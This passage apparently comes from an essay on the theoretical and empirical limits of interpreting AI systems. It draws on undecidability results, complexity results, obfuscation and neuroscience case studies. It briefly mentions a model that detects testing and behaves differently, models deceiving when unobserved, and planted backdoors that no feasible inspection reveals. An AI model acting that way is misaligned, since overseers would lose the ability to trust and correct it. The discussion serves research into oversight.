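Alan Turing proved this last point in 1936. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

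In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about behaviour. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. No method can decide for all programs whether they have such a property, unless all of them have it or none do. Suppose an auditor could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". We could take any program P and write a new one that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so the auditor could also tell us whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible to decide for all programs. The same argument works for other properties of behaviour.

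Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, apply Rice's theorem to neuroscience. They borrow the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's idea that people who understand a system can fix it. Their interpreter receives the full description of a network, including what each node computes, and must summarise it as a program of limited length. Given a class of desired behaviours, such as all those in which an addictive stimulus is no longer rewarding, this program must output the smallest set of changes that would bring about one of them. Each change alters what one node computes at one moment. The length limit prevents the interpreter from storing a table of every possible change and its effect.

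They prove that no program can do this for every network whose nodes can hold infinitely many values, such as any fraction. This remains true if the summary may be as long as the interpreter likes, provided that it cannot try out changes on the network. The proof takes two steps:

1. Networks of this kind can carry out any computation that a computer can, so Rice's theorem applies to them.
2. Someone asks for the smallest set of changes that gives a network a certain behaviour. If the answer is that no changes are needed, the network behaves that way already, and any other answer means that it doesn't. A universal reverse engineer could therefore decide what Rice proved undecidable.

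By a similar argument, no program can tell for every such network whether a given node ever becomes active. These results limit prediction, readout and explanation, where explanation has a demanding sense that includes control. They do not limit copying, because the interpreter has the full description from the start.

These limits also rule out only a method that works in every case. Gurushankar and Grover give examples in which reverse engineering succeeds completely. In one, a message crosses a square grid of nodes along the diagonal, and the task is to redirect it to another node. The interpreter needs only a short rule for the path from that node to the diagonal, no matter how large the grid is.

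The theorem does not apply to a network that runs on a real computer. Such a network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and according to the paper, the problem becomes decidable when nodes can hold only finitely many values. In principle, the interpreter can try every input. The staircase lamp has four. A network with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would take some 40,000 years. The number of possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a small icon, has 237 digits. No superintelligence could check them all, so it would have to find some structure in the network that lets it deal with many inputs at once.

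### Small machines that nobody can predict

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, is a good test of whether a clever interpreter can always find that structure if the subject is small enough. A Turing machine reads an endless tape one square at a time. For each internal state and each symbol the machine can read, a table lists what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The problem is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops, leaving out machines that never stop. For one, two, three and four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

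In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record meant showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever, and there are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof in 2024 and verified it with Coq, software that checks every logical step. General methods, such as programs that look for repeating patterns, handled almost all the machines, but a handful had to be analyzed individually. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating cycle only after about 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the cycle by simulating the machine one step at a time.

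With six states, the problem involves open questions in mathematics. The table for a machine called Antihydra has just 12 entries, and its discoverers worked out what it does. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Among the first eight numbers, six are even and two are odd. If odd and even numbers are about equally common in the long run, the machine almost certainly never stops, but nobody knows how to prove it. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle since the 1930s. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

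People can copy Antihydra, read its state at any step and explain it in a few sentences, yet nobody has proved whether it will stop. A superintelligence might find a proof. For some other machines, being better at proving things from the standard axioms of mathematics would not help. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states. If a somewhat stronger set of axioms is consistent, this machine runs forever, but nobody can prove that it does from the standard axioms.

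All these difficulties concern behavior over unlimited time. We can find out whether Antihydra stops within a billion steps by running it. Someone who oversees an AI system usually cares about a limited period too, and the Busy Beaver results bear mainly on guarantees that a system will never do something.

### Predicting a subject without running it

Shane Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program. The predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next, and it learns the sequence if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

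For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor gets every bit wrong, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a short program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. For example, if the predictor always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 010101 and so on. Legg also showed that good enough predictors exist for every n. But for any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor is good enough.

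The theorem allows a complex interpreter to predict a simple subject, as the strong claim requires. It seems less favourable to people who want to predict a more complex AI system from its past behaviour, but they need to predict only that system, whose behaviour may be regular, rather than every possible system of that complexity. Complexity in Legg's sense also differs from intelligence, since a long table of random numbers is very complex but cannot do anything. An interpreter who has the subject's weights can make up any shortfall in complexity by adding them to its own program. It could then predict the subject by running it, though that would amount to copying.

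For some systems, the only general way to find out what they will do may be to follow their rules step by step. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible.

Two of the simplest systems he has studied illustrate the difference. In each, a row of black and white cells changes according to a fixed rule, starting from a single black cell. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The pattern follows a formula, so we can find the colour of any cell at step one million by comparing two binary numbers of 20 digits. Rule 30 is barely more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell turns black only when both it and its right neighbour were white. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Rule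 30 or proved that none exists.

For some other computations, there is a proof. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that giving a computer more time lets it solve problems it could not solve before. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps for inputs of length n, but no program can solve them in n² steps. The proof again uses a contrary program, which simulates another program for a limited time and then gives the opposite answer.

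*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that irreducibility will defeat attempts to predict advanced AI systems from their internal data. It compares these systems to ecosystems. Ecologists can often explain in hindsight why an invasive species spread, but they cannot predict it, because the outcome depends on so many interactions with a changing environment. The essay concludes that the most efficient way to learn what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment. It blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up. According to the essay, simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only narrow ones, such as R. A. Fisher's prediction that most sexually reproducing species should have about equal numbers of male and female offspring.

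Readers of the essay replied that narrow predictions may be all we need. One agreed that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, without running it, but said that someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, an interpreter might find that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently depending on the result, without being able to predict each of its actions. Another reader pointed out that we make useful predictions about people all the time from their goals, habits and knowledge. The essay's author accepted this, but answered that researchers would infer an AI's intentions from the environments they had tested, with no guarantee that the inference would hold in a new one. Another commenter replied that every science except fundamental physics relies on simplified models without guarantees.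 Such models work well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and nobody yet knows which interpretability will resemble.

Wolfram's own view partly supports the critics. He holds that any irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning regular features that an observer can predict without following every step. Brains cope with the world by exploiting these pockets, and he suggests that a bigger brain might keep more of them in mind. If so, a superintelligence would find more ways to predict a lesser mind than people can. A mechanistic estimate of a network's average performance would exploit one such pocket. But the argument doesn't show that any pocket would let an overseer answer the question they most care about, such as whether a model would deceive people if it could get away with it.

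The essay's argument from the Human Brain Project is weak. One commenter blamed the project's failure on management and strategy, and the project also lacked the exact readings and repeatable experiments that are routine with artificial networks. Chaos may also make brains harder to predict. Turing noted that small errors do not snowball in a digital machine, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they consider the evidence for the brain as a whole unsettled. A superintelligence could still sometimes predict the statistics of a chaotic system.

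### The cost of finding a circuit

Interpretability researchers often look for the smallest circuit that can produce a given answer. Testing every combination of neurons is impractical even in a network of 300 neurons, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) mention the suspicion that searching for explanations at such a fine level may be computationally infeasible in large models. They add that higher-level explanations, which ignore individual neurons, may be easier to find.

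Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined the suspicion mathematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They defined many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which each layer feeds the next. For example, the interpreter might look for neurons that are sufficient for an answer, or for neurons without which the answer changes, on one input or on all inputs. They found that many versions are NP-hard or worse. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

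One can prove that finding circuits is hard by building a network around a puzzle already known to be hard. Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. We construct a network with a neuron for each junction, a neuron for each corridor, and an output neuron. A corridor neuron is active if at least one of its two junction neurons is, and the output neuron is active only if all the corridor neurons are. The smallest set of junction neurons that keeps the output active then corresponds to the junctions where the guards should stand. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would therefore solve the guard puzzle quickly for any museum.

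Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many of the problems they studied remain hard even when the circuit or some feature of the network is small, and even when an approximate answer would do. These results limit what any interpreter can explain in a reasonable time. But they also found useful problems that an interpreter can solve quickly. For instance, it can find a circuit that is sufficient to produce an answer and contains at least one neuron that the circuit needs to do so. An empty circuit is not sufficient and the whole network is, so the interpreter can repeatedly halve the range between them until it finds a neuron whose addition makes the circuit sufficient. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests.

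Results of this kind mean only that any fast method will fail on some networks, which may be strange constructions like the museum network. Industrial software regularly solves logic problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-hard, because the cases engineers meet have structure that the software can exploit. Training is an even closer comparison. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to find weights that fit a given set of examples, even for a certain network of three neurons. Engineers could still train networks with billions of weights because they never needed a method that always finds a perfect fit. An interpreter may likewise need only circuits that are good enough, in networks that are easier than the worst case. Only experiments can show how often trained networks are easy in this way, and a superintelligence would be better placed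 than we are to notice what makes them easy.

### Programs made to resist reading

Cryptographers study how well they can disguise a program's code, and one of their results favours the interpreter. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can disguise every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. They constructed programs with a secret that an interpreter can extract from the code of any working version but could not feasibly discover by trying inputs.

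They also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. Under this weaker goal, if somebody obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input, no interpreter with feasible computing power can tell which one it was noticeably more often than by guessing.

For example, we could write one program that sorts short lists by bubble sort and another that uses a faster method, then pad them to the same size and running time. A superintelligence given an obfuscated version of one could still copy it, run it and notice that it sorts lists, but it could not work out which method the programmer had used. The guarantee thus limits explanation as well as the readout of intermediate steps. It could also keep an interpreter from identifying attitudes. The strange accounts of Nora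 and her umbrella correspond to programs that behave identically in every situation, and obfuscation could conceal which of those programs was the original.

In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a method that provides this guarantee if several mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. One is to solve a large system of linear equations when some contain random errors. The proof shows that anyone who could tell two obfuscated programs apart could also solve at least one of these problems efficiently. Cryptographers have studied the problems for years, but nobody has proved that they are hard, and a large quantum computer could solve one of them. Even if the problems are hard, an interpreter with unlimited time, such as Laplace's intelligence, could break the method.

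Under similar assumptions, other cryptographers have proved that someone who trains a network can plant hidden behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would reveal. If the assumptions hold, complete internal data and any realistic amount of intelligence are not always enough to recover how a program worked before somebody disguised it. However, known obfuscation methods make programs so large and slow that nobody could use these methods on a modern language model. Ordinary training is not meant to hide anything, and nobody has shown that it produces comparable disguises by accident. Researchers can find out whether it does by trying to interpret systems that nobody has deliberately disguised.

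## Tests on a microprocessor and on nervous systems

Nobody has deliberately obscured the wiring of a worm's nervous system or of a 1970s computer chip. People are far more intelligent than either and have had decades to study both. If plenty of data and a large lead in intelligence were enough, people should fully understand both by now.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, as if it were the brain of a small animal. The chip powered the Apple I, and an almost identical version powered an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run old video games, and it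 gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the animal's behaviours.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then fetches the next. An instruction might send the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each) to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of one-digit adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

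One such method is to see what an animal can no longer do after an injury. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game:

- 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game.
- 1,560 stopped all three games.
- 200 stopped two games.
- 186 stopped just one.

The transistors do small jobs, such as part of an addition, and a game fails without one of them only because it needs that job done before its first picture. An incautious researcher might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a display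 needs a video card, but she doesn't learn how a video card works.

Neuroscientists also measure tuning, which is how a neuron's activity varies with some property of what the animal sees or does. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording measured how the rate of switching on varied with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, with curves like those in papers about the visual system. The five shown in detail have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They probably appeared tuned because their activity, like the picture, differed between stages of the game.

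The analysis of the wiring did better. Jonas and Kording analyzed part of the chip with an algorithm that sorts components by their connections. It found one group of transistors that holds a value between clock ticks, another that mostly inverts signals, and another that controls access to three registers. These groups do differ in function, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, so a biologist who took the groups for cell types would have been wrong. Nor could the biologist have learned from the groups that the chip executes instructions.

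Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The average activity of patches of the chip rose and fell in rhythms much like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. An analysis of which parts influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results, but during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also condensed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. They had a perfect copy of the chip and could read some of its signals correctly, but they still could not explain how it worked.

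The paper divided neuroscientists even before its formal publication. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some people at a workshop told Jonas they had had the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison misleading. A chip runs any number of programs on the same hardware, whereas learning constantly changes the brain's hardware. Brains also have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and they don't respond to the same situation the same way each time.

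Jonas and Kording point out that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of component and no random variation, and the experimenter can do anything to it. A better objection is that the test was fairly weak. The chip only started up three games, and the researchers applied each method largely in its standard form, without using the results to design the next experiment. They admit that they would have learned more from damaging single transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one sum over and over. They also say that if they had known that microprocessors contain adders, they could have looked for them. People who reverse-engineer old chips from photographs do this successfully. As in the alien hash table example, the answer was in the data, and the people who could find it already had the concept.

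Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes a fairer test. Artificial networks resemble brains more than chips do, because they learn their connections and distribute their processing over many simple units. She also sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works, since a researcher who knows the right answer may steer the analysis towards it. A method passes her test if it suggests a hypothesis that further experiments confirm. Analysing units by their tuning has already done badly on artificial networks, where several studies found that sharply tuned units matter much less to performance than neuroscientists' attention to them would suggest, and that a network with sharper tuning sometimes performs worse.

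### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each one from worm to worm. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of the connections between them. The map had gaps, the largest in the nerve cord along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which addressed these gaps in 2011, says that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

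The wiring diagram hasn't been sufficient for simulating the worm's nervous system. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody could yet simulate any animal's entire nervous system. By this they meant finding out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, then combining the results into a model that behaves like the animal when connected to a simulated body. An open project called OpenWorm had tried, using data others had published. It had a good account of the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but it lacked measurements of how neurons affect one another, which the wiring diagram does not supply. Haspel and colleagues quote two neuroscientists, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who doubted that anyone could work out the dynamics of even two neurons from a wiring diagram.

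Later that year, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Princeton published measurements of this kind in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second and watched the rest. From 113 worms they obtained data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

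Randi and colleagues compared the atlas with a simulation based on the wiring. They set the strength of each connection from the number of contacts between the two neurons, and used gene activity to estimate whether the connection excites or inhibits. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but its predictions were poor overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair, it scored below 0. They then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. This improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

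Part of the reason seemed to be that neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses of three of these neurons shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, through links that even a perfect anatomical map would not show.

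A year later, in the 2024 preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, the same laboratory seemed to find the opposite. Its model allows a connection between two neurons only where the anatomical map has one, and learns the strength of each connection from recorded activity. Because worms differ, measurements from real worms predict another worm's responses imperfectly. On worms it had not learned from, the model did 92 per cent as well as these differences allow. Versions with scrambled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not on the map did not help.

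The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) explains how both findings can be true. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, says that most signals do travel along the wires, but by long, roundabout routes. A neuron may excite a neighbour that then silences it, for example, so nobody can predict the result without knowing how strong each connection is. The map shows where signals can go, but a researcher has to record a living worm to learn which routes they take.

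The score of 92 per cent makes the model look slightly better than it is, because worms vary so much that the limit itself is low. Matthew Creamer, who built the model, told The Transmitter that this variation may also hide some of the wireless signalling, and that such signals may matter a great deal for particular pairs of neurons even if they matter little on average. The recordings may also not reflect natural activity, because the worms in the 2023 experiments could not move, and even when free the engineered strain crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed.

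The model predicts well, but it is a list of fitted numbers, much like the weights of an artificial network. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, remarked that the information about where the causes lie is only inside the model. Attempts to find a simpler pattern that would explain it have had little success. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the neurons with the most connections on the map to those with the most links in the atlas, and found only one pair, AVEL and AVER, on both lists. Small parts of the worm are more promising. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulated the neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Left undisturbed, the simulated neurons settled into a state where the forward group was more active,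 so the circuit seems biased towards crawling forwards.

Nobody has explained why stimulating the same neuron in the same way produces different responses in genetically identical worms, or even in one worm at different times. Hunger, arousal and past experience are possible causes.

### Many crabs, one rhythm

Crabs and lobsters grind and filter food in their stomachs, using muscles driven by a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion. Neuroscientists have recorded from it for decades and know how its cells connect. It also keeps producing rhythmic activity in a dish, which makes it unusually convenient to study.

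In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the circuit's rhythm determines its properties. They simulated part of it as three cells that fire in turn. They gave each cell one of several sets of electrical properties and each connection one of several strengths, and ran all of the more than 20 million combinations. About 450,000, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that met every criterion they had taken from living lobsters. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though the same connection was many times stronger in one than in another. Marder's laboratory later measured healthy crabs and found that some properties of the same neuron differ two- to fourfold between animals.

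The problem of rival interpretations arises here too, and we can count the rivals. An interpreter with only a perfect recording of the rhythm would still have hundreds of thousands of candidate circuits. Haspel and colleagues conclude that, in the worm, it is essentially impossible to work out how neurons affect each other from behaviour, or even from their ordinary activity. They want experiments that stimulate the neurons instead.

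Because of these differences, crab circuits that keep the same rhythm at normal temperatures fail in different ways when the water becomes too warm. Chemicals in the crab's body also strengthen some connections and weaken others, so the same wiring map allows for several possible circuits and does not determine what the circuit will do at a given moment.

An interpreter who could measure one crab completely would know which of the many circuits it had, but not which features of that circuit were essential to the rhythm. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015), Gao and Ganguli recommend studying the whole space of circuits that could produce the rhythm. Features that all of them share are probably essential, while those that vary freely may be accidents of one animal's history. They cite work on the network that controls cell division in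 yeast. A vast number of other networks would reproduce the data, but only 3 per cent of them would withstand disturbances better than the real one. This suggests that evolution favoured robustness, an explanation that a list of the yeast's own connections would not provide.

### Flies and mice

A fruit fly has roughly 130,000 neurons, and researchers published the complete wiring of an adult's brain in 2024. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) showed that knowing a circuit's wiring and what it is for can predict much of its activity, even without measurements of the strengths of its connections. They built a model from the wiring of 64 types of cell that help the fly to see movement. The model had about 45,000 neurons but only 734 unknown numbers, because all cells of one type shared the same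 properties. The researchers trained it to detect motion in videos, without fitting it to any recordings of neurons. Its cells still behaved much like real ones, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model, and the versions that detected motion best tended to match the real fly better. The crab results might have led us to expect failure, since many different settings of the unknown numbers should detect motion equally well, and the 50 versions did include several kinds of solution. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method works better when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains, because sparse wiring rules out more of the alternatives. But the method requires knowing the task beforehand, and for most of a brain, nobody can name the task as exactly as we can name motion detection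 for an eye. Even in the fly's visual system, some cells do not respond as the wiring predicts, according to The Transmitter.

Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the entire fly brain in 2024 with an even simpler method. They gave every neuron the same basic properties and set the strength of each connection by its number of contacts. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to neurons that make the fly extend its proboscis to feed, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the details. Taste and feeding are close together in the fly's wiring, which must have helped. The same method would probably do worse for a behaviour that depends on memory or hunger.

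Another paper from 2024, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, offers some hope that a brain can be studied in pieces. In a mathematical model based on the fly brain's wiring, activity stayed mostly within small groups of neurons that had little effect on the rest, even though almost any two neurons in the fly are only a few connections apart. Researchers will have to stimulate real neurons to find out whether the same is true of living brains.

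By 2025 neuroscientists had nearly complete maps of the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. Several laboratories began connecting these maps to simulated bodies, and some people described the results as uploaded flies. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built a deliberately absurd one to show what can go wrong. They gave a simulated fly the brain of a worm:

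1. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* with the published wiring.
2. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, without regard to what those neurons normally sense.
3. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, and rewarded it for matching the movements of real flies.

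The simulated creature walked with highly realistic leg movements. Worms have no legs, and a real fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the artificial network between brain and body, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected brain would have worked just as well. So a simulation that moves like an animal is no evidence that its brain works like the animal's. The 2024 worm model passed a much stricter test, in which the researchers scrambled its wiring and its performance collapsed.

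Brunton and colleagues don't reject models of this kind. The approach has correctly predicted what some visual neurons respond to, and in 2025 members of the same group used a simulation of the fly's wiring to identify a circuit that may generate the rhythm of walking. Because this prediction is about particular neurons, experimenters can test it by silencing them.

Mice have about 70 million neurons. In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The mapped tissue is roughly a five-hundredth of the brain and contains about half a billion synapses. Before cutting it up, the researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The combined data revealed at least one general rule, which is that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even when they lie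 in different layers or areas.

The consortium also trained an artificial network on natural videos and recordings from several mice. The network could then predict how neurons respond to quite different pictures, such as moving dots. Its predictions came from recorded activity, not from the wiring map, so this is another case in which researchers can predict more than they can explain. Mouse wiring is also limited as evidence because many synapses appear to be silent, meaning that the connection exists but carries no signal.

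### Turning brain recordings into text

Human brains are far more complex than any of these models, but readout from them has improved faster than any other kind of understanding discussed here. In 2021 David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with a man who had lost his speech after a stroke. They used a sheet of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain to record 22 hours of activity while he tried to say single words from a list of 50, and trained a program to recognise the words. It picked the right one 47 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. When he attempted whole sentences, the program got about 60 per cent of the words wrong. Adding a language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another, reduced the error rate to about 26 per cent, compared with 92 per cent by chance.

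Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported much better results in 2024 with a man who had the nerve disease ALS. They implanted 256 electrodes in his cortex, where electrodes can pick up the firing of individual neurons. With half an hour of training data, the system reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on a vocabulary of 50 words. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90 per cent on a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and it later settled at 97.5 per cent.

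Both better models and better recordings contributed. The language model cut Moses's errors by more than half without any new data from the brain. But a language model can't account for how well Card's team did on 50 words with a fraction of the recording time, which was probably due mostly to the electrodes. The two participants had different illnesses, which may also have affected the results. A Stanford team that used 128 electrodes inside the cortex estimated in 2023 that each doubling of the electrode count would cut errors by nearly half.

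All of these systems learned to identify words from examples in which the researchers already knew what the person was trying to say, not from brain activity alone, and the person had to cooperate. They pick up commands to the speech muscles, which come late in the process of producing speech. They do not show how the brain chose the words, and they would transcribe a lie as accurately as a true statement.

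### Missing measurements or missing theory

Konrad Kording co-wrote both the chip paper and the call to reverse-engineer the worm, but the two papers seem to attribute failure to different causes. Jonas and Kording argue that even unlimited data would not lead to a real understanding of the brain. Haspel and colleagues write that, in the failure to simulate the worm, "data was the limiting factor all along."

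The conflict comes mostly from a difference in aims. Haspel and colleagues want a simulation, which means copying and predicting, and they regard it as a first step towards explanation. Missing measurements explain much of the failure to simulate the worm. When the Princeton laboratory combined the worm's wiring with recordings of its activity, prediction improved sharply. For the chip, researchers had every measurement and a perfect simulation from the start, but they still lacked an explanation.

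Gao and Ganguli had put this to neuroscientists as a thought experiment two years before the final version of the chip paper appeared. They asked what we would do with the data if we could measure every connection in a circuit, all its activity and all the changes that learning makes, while the animal behaved freely. Even a simulation accurate to the molecule would not satisfy them if running it were the only way to predict the animal's behavior. They borrowed a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. Engineers, for example, can say a good deal about how water will flow past a bridge without calculating the path of every drop. By this test, someone who has the formula for Rule 90 understands that rule, but someone who can only run Rule 30 doesn't yet understand it.

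Gao and Ganguli also doubt that recording more neurons is always the right way to get better data. At the rate of progress they observed, it would take more than a century to record all the neurons in a typical mammalian circuit, but that may be unnecessary. During a simple task, the activity of hundreds of neurons usually follows a few underlying patterns. Gao and Ganguli define a quantity called neuronal task complexity, roughly the number of different activity patterns that could appear during an experiment if activity changes smoothly with the task. If the patterns are spread over the neurons more or less at random, the number of neurons one needs to record grows only with the logarithm of this complexity. Raising the complexity from 100 to 10,000, for example, would only double the number of neurons needed, other things being equal. Recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions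 fitted the theory.

So someone who records ten times as many neurons during the same simple reach will learn almost nothing new. To learn more, they need the animal to do something more varied. Jonas and Kording's chip study illustrates this, since they recorded every transistor, but only while the games were starting up.

The history of human brain research also counts against relying on measurement alone. According to Vilas and colleagues, large mapping projects were expected to explain thought by describing the brain's parts in enough detail, but the results were disappointing for two reasons. A part of the brain rarely corresponds to one mental function, and there are too many parts and combinations to study without a theory to narrow the choice. For example, neuroscientists had long known which regions were involved in speech, but they made progress on what each one does only after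 others had proposed, on theoretical grounds, the steps a listener must go through to recognise words.

Theory can sometimes replace measurements. Lappalainen and colleagues did not know the strengths of the fly's connections, but they knew that the circuit detects motion, and that was enough to recover much of what recordings would have shown. A superintelligence with better guesses about what each circuit is for might do the same for a much larger part of a brain. The fly result is the most favourable evidence this work offers for the strong claim. But in the crab, a great many possible circuits fit a correct idea of what the circuit does, and reasoning alone could not show which of them a particular crab has.

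Missing theory is harder to use as an argument for or against the strong claim. We know the chip has a short explanation because people designed it from one, but nobody knows whether the worm has one. Its 302 neurons may work by a few principles that a more capable mind would spot, or the fitted model, with its long list of strengths, may be close to the shortest description there is. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value, for both brains and artificial networks, but she grants that a satisfying one is not guaranteed. Gao and Ganguli suggested looking for the answer in artificial networks, where a failure to understand could not be due to poor recordings.

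## Tiny neural networks whose every number is known

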